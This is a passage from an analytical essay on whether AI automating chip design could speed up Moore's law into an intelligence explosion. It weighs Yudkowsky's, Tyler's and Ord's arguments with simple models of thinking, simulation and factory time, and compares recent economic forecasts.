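Yudkowsky once raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's law continuing at its old pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would continue because of machine superintelligence, and seemed to suggest that making better chips might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason the two rates should match.

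Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky, objected in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the abilities of the engineers behind Moore's law had never been fixed. Their brains had hardly changed, but they had gained better education, better software, faster computers and the internet. On this view, machines have been helping to design better machines for decades, which has produced the exponential trend we already see. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses chips that power better chip design tools as its example of a past technological feedback loop.

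A simple formula helps to test the objection. Suppose that

pace of progress = thinking × tools / difficulty

The pace has been roughly steady, so difficulty must have grown about as fast as thinking and tools combined. If the researchers' own speed doubled with every generation, while tools and difficulty kept growing as before, the pace would rise, however much the tools contributed in the past. Tyler is right that the trend already includes better tools, and that another generation of faster simulators is not in itself a reason to expect acceleration. But the trend doesn't include researchers who think faster with each generation, so his objection doesn't rule out the acceleration Yudkowsky had in mind.

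The objection is stronger if the effects of faster thinking and faster tools don't multiply. If a project has to wait for its simulations no matter how fast its designers think, as in Amdahl's law, faster thinking soon adds very little.

### The rising cost of Moore's law

The industry has needed more and more people to keep improving chips, which shows that the work has become harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

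The 18-fold increase in research is a less serious obstacle to a feedback loop than it sounds, because it is small compared with how much the chips have improved. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which multiplied density more than 30 million times. Research therefore grew by about 12% per doubling.

In Yudkowsky's stepwise version, the second doubling would then need 12% more work. The researchers would be thinking twice as fast, so it would take 10.1 months instead of nine. The third would take 5.7 months instead of 4.5, and the whole series would take 41 months instead of 36.

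Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a similar test that economists apply to AI software. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind them, returns to research are strong enough for a feedback loop to keep accelerating. Chip density passes this test easily, since it doubled 25 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times.

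The 12% may even be too high for researchers who think faster. Eighteen times as many people don't get 18 times as much done, because some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Yudkowsky points out that Intel could have afforded to double its research staff but evidently didn't expect this to bring new chips twice as soon. Researchers who think 18 times as fast, however, can make one discovery after another 18 times as quickly, at least where they don't have to wait for experiments.

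Rising difficulty would therefore not stop the loop. But these calculations count only research effort and assume that faster chips can speed up all of it. They leave out the months researchers spend waiting for a simulation or a wafer.

### A generation in three parts

A simple model adds the waiting back in. Suppose a generation of chips takes 24 months, with 14 months of thinking, six of computing and four of manufacturing. The numbers are only illustrative, although computing takes up 30% of the design time, as in the guess from 2012. Four months is also optimistic for manufacturing, because a 2-nanometre process typically needs that long for the wafers alone. The length of a generation in months is then

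14/k + 6 × (simulation work / computing power) + 4

where k is the thinking speedup, and the work and the computing power both start at 1. Suppose also that each generation doubles the available computing power.

If the AI thinks so fast that the first term disappears, a generation takes ten months and arrives 2.4 times as fast. The length of later generations depends on how quickly the simulation work grows. If it doubles whenever computing power doubles, as Harris saw at Intel, simulation still takes six months, so every generation takes ten months and progress remains exponential at a higher rate. Over ten years, computing power would double 12 times instead of five, growing about 4,000-fold instead of 32-fold.

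If the simulation work stays the same, each new generation of chips halves the time that work takes. The first generation takes ten months, the second seven, the third five and a half, and later ones get closer to four. Ten generations take 52 months, compared with 100 months if the work keeps growing and 240 months with human engineers. But the speedup over the human pace can never exceed sixfold, because the factory still takes four months per generation.

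These figures assume an AI that thinks extremely fast from the start. The table shows what happens if the AI begins at human speed and thinks twice as fast with each generation of chips, as Yudkowsky's uploads do. All lengths are in months.

| Generation | Only thinking speeds up | Thinking and computing speed up | Manufacturing speeds up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 12 |
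| 3 | 13.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| Total for ten generations | 128 | 80 | 48 |

The last column shows Yudkowsky's model with a first generation that takes 24 months. Its tenth generation takes less than a day and a half, including the factory's work. In the other two columns, most of the acceleration comes in the first few generations, and after that new chips arrive at nearly regular intervals.

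Even the first column may be too fast, because a chip with twice the computing power may run twice as many copies of a language model without making any copy think faster.

### Will the simulation work keep growing?

A chip with twice as many circuits takes about twice as long to simulate for the same number of clock cycles. If it also runs longer programs, engineers may want to simulate more cycles, and simulation time then grows faster than the number of circuits.

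This seems to have happened at Intel, where computing capacity for chip design grew about five times as much as the transistor count of its processors between 2004 and early 2016. If the power of a single server grew about as fast as the transistor count, Intel needed about five times as many servers by the end, or about 30% more with each two-year generation. With the same increase per generation, ten-month generations would require nearly 40% more servers every year. If a company stopped adding servers, each generation would spend longer in simulation than the one before.

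Some of this growth was probably a choice. As computing became cheaper, engineers could afford tests they would otherwise have skipped. A company that cared more about speed could drop some of them.

The work of checking an AI processor's design could grow more slowly than the chip's computing power, because the chip contains many copies of the same circuit. A chip with twice as many copies has about the same number of different parts to check, although engineers still have to test how the copies work together.

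Engineers could also save work by reusing the results of earlier checks. Wang illustrates this with a made-up project of 100 time units, of which 20 go to writing the design, 70 to checking it and ten to coordination and review. Writing the design 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.23 times as fast. If engineers also repeat only a quarter of the checks, the project becomes 3.08 times as fast, even with four extra units for tracking which results are still valid. But if a change affects the whole chip, engineers have to repeat every check and the four units of tracking are wasted, so the project is only 1.18 times as fast.

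A new generation of chips is closer to the second case. It usually brings a new manufacturing process, which invalidates all the old timing and layout results, though proofs about the logic of an unchanged block could carry over.

### Overlapping projects

Chip companies start work on the next chip before the current one comes out. If two teams each take 24 months per chip and begin a year apart, the company has a new chip every 12 months. With instant thinking, each project in the model would take ten months, and two teams could deliver a chip every five months.

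Adding teams with overlapping projects shortens the interval between chips, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop. Each project has to start with the chips that already exist, and its own chip can't help anyone until the project is over. Chips that arrive in the meantime can speed up the remaining simulations, but by then the team has already chosen its architecture. Each team also learns less from the one before it, because it has to write its specification before it has seen the earlier team's chip working.

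Steps within a project overlap too. Wang notes that this can shorten a project without reducing the work. It can also mean that a faster design step saves no time, if the finished design then has to wait for a review or a free machine.

The loop also takes longer than making the first chip. New chips can't speed up the thinking or the simulations behind their successors until a factory has produced thousands of them and someone has installed them in servers. OpenAI planned to deploy the first Jalapeño chips about 13 months after tape-out. If the model's last stage takes 13 months instead of four, the whole loop takes 33 months with human engineers and 19 months with instant thinking, so the speedup falls from 2.4 to 1.7.

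### Better designs without better transistors

In the model so far, every generation doubles computing power, even when generations come every ten months. But half or more of that doubling may come from smaller or better transistors, which a fast designer can't use until a manufacturer has finished developing them.

Suppose a better design and a better process each multiply computing power by 1.41, so that together they double it every 24 months. If instant thinking brings a new design every ten months while new processes still come every 24, computing power doubles about every 14 months. Progress is then 1.7 times as fast as before, even though new designs come 2.4 times as often.

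This pace would probably not last. Each new design on the same process needs an improvement that earlier designers missed, and the number of possible improvements is limited when the transistors stay the same. Engineers could also build larger packages with more silicon, but these cost more to make and use more electricity.

AI might speed up process development, since much of that work is engineering thought. But even an AI that thought instantly would have to wait about four months for each full manufacturing run, so it would save much time only if it learned enough from each run to need fewer of them.

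### When the loop can't get any shorter

Ord explains in general terms how the length of the loop limits growth. He calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the "generation time". In many models of AI progress, growth is smooth, and each small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. If the feedback is strong enough, the curve in these models reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that if improvements come in separate generations, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

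The time per generation also has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already worked out how fast that is for chips. If the first generation takes 24 months and the nth takes 1/n as long, the total is 24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The first ten generations take 70 months. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n² as long, the total is 24 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 39 months.

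If a generation has a minimum length, such as the four months in the factory, the infinite result is impossible, however large the gains from each generation. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. In the scenario he finds quite plausible, progress is exponential at first, speeds up as AI takes over the research, and then settles into faster exponential growth once the loop can't get shorter. Much later, it levels off as the technology approaches its limits. The first two columns of the table follow the early part of this path.

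A fixed generation time doesn't rule out faster-than-exponential growth. If one ten-month generation doubled computing power, the next multiplied it by four and the one after by eight, the growth rate would keep rising. An AI with ten subjective centuries for each design might find larger improvements than people do, though so far the gain per generation of chips has not tended to grow.

Ord also emphasises that different loops vary greatly in length. An AI can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography would take decades. The fast loops run out of improvements if the slow ones make no progress. The same applies to loops within a chip project. An AI could improve a simulator every day, but the simulator would soon be about as fast as existing processors allow, and further gains would require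 new processors.

### What forecasts assume about chips

By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected better chips to play much of a role. He thought an AI would gain more from improving its own algorithms and moving to existing computers, because new chip factories take too long to build. An improvement of 0.1% per hour, if it continued, would multiply the AI's abilities by about 6,300 in a year, far more than an investment that multiplied them by 100 in the same time. Yudkowsky accepted that improvements to the code would eventually run out. An AI might then have to turn to hardware, unless it had found a way to build things without today's kind of factory.

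He also suggested that we can tell whether slow instruments would hold fast thinkers back by checking whether the instruments sit idle. Most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which implies that people, not equipment, set the pace. In astronomy, where researchers compete for every minute on a telescope, faster-thinking astronomers might only be more frustrated. By this test, chip design falls between the two, since the engineers go home but many of their simulations run all night. Chip factories are like telescopes, because their owners try to keep every machine busy.

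More recent forecasts also expect the speedup to be uneven. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with faster progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. Chip design relies mostly on reasoning and simulation, while process development relies mostly on slow or expensive experiments.

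The essay illustrates such a pace by imagining the past century going ten times as fast. The number of transistors on a chip would then have grown a million-fold in four years, doubling every 2.4 months. A factory that takes four months to process a wafer could not keep up unless each generation brought more than a doubling. This is a thought experiment about history, not a forecast for chips, but it shows how much faster factories would have to become for chip progress to speed up tenfold too.

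The essay's main forecast doesn't depend on chips improving that fast. The essay estimates that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold a year. A factor of 10 comes from models that need less computing for the same work, and a factor of only 2.5 comes from more computing hardware, which includes buying more chips as well as designing better ones. If hardware stopped improving, the growth would still be tenfold a year for as long as the software gains lasted.

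*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, puts worldwide spending on hardware research at about $100 billion a year. It assumes that the rate of hardware progress is proportional to this spending raised to the power of 0.14. A hundred times as much spending would then make progress only 1.9 times as fast, less than the 2.4 times that instant thinking achieves in the three-part model.

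The 0.14 is based on data from Stockfish, a chess program, rather than from the chip industry. The model starts with an estimate of 0.4 for Stockfish, which had the best data available, and multiplies it by 0.35 because spending more money on research doesn't bring in proportionally more researchers. This reduction may be unnecessary for AI researchers, because a company can run more copies as soon as it has the computers. Using 0.4 alone, a hundredfold increase in research would make progress 6.3 times faster. Chip development could speed up that much only if AI also shortened the time spent in the factory, since the three-part model allows a speedup of at most six even in the best case.

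Economists have also begun to model several feedback loops together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Better chips could then speed up AI software, and better software could speed up chip design, so neither loop would have to be strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar financial loop, in which AI raises output and some of the resulting income buys more computing.

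The financial loop can increase computing power without a new generation of chips, because a company can buy more of the current one. But TSMC's most advanced production lines are almost fully booked, so a large increase would require new factories. These need scanners that arrive more than a year after the order.
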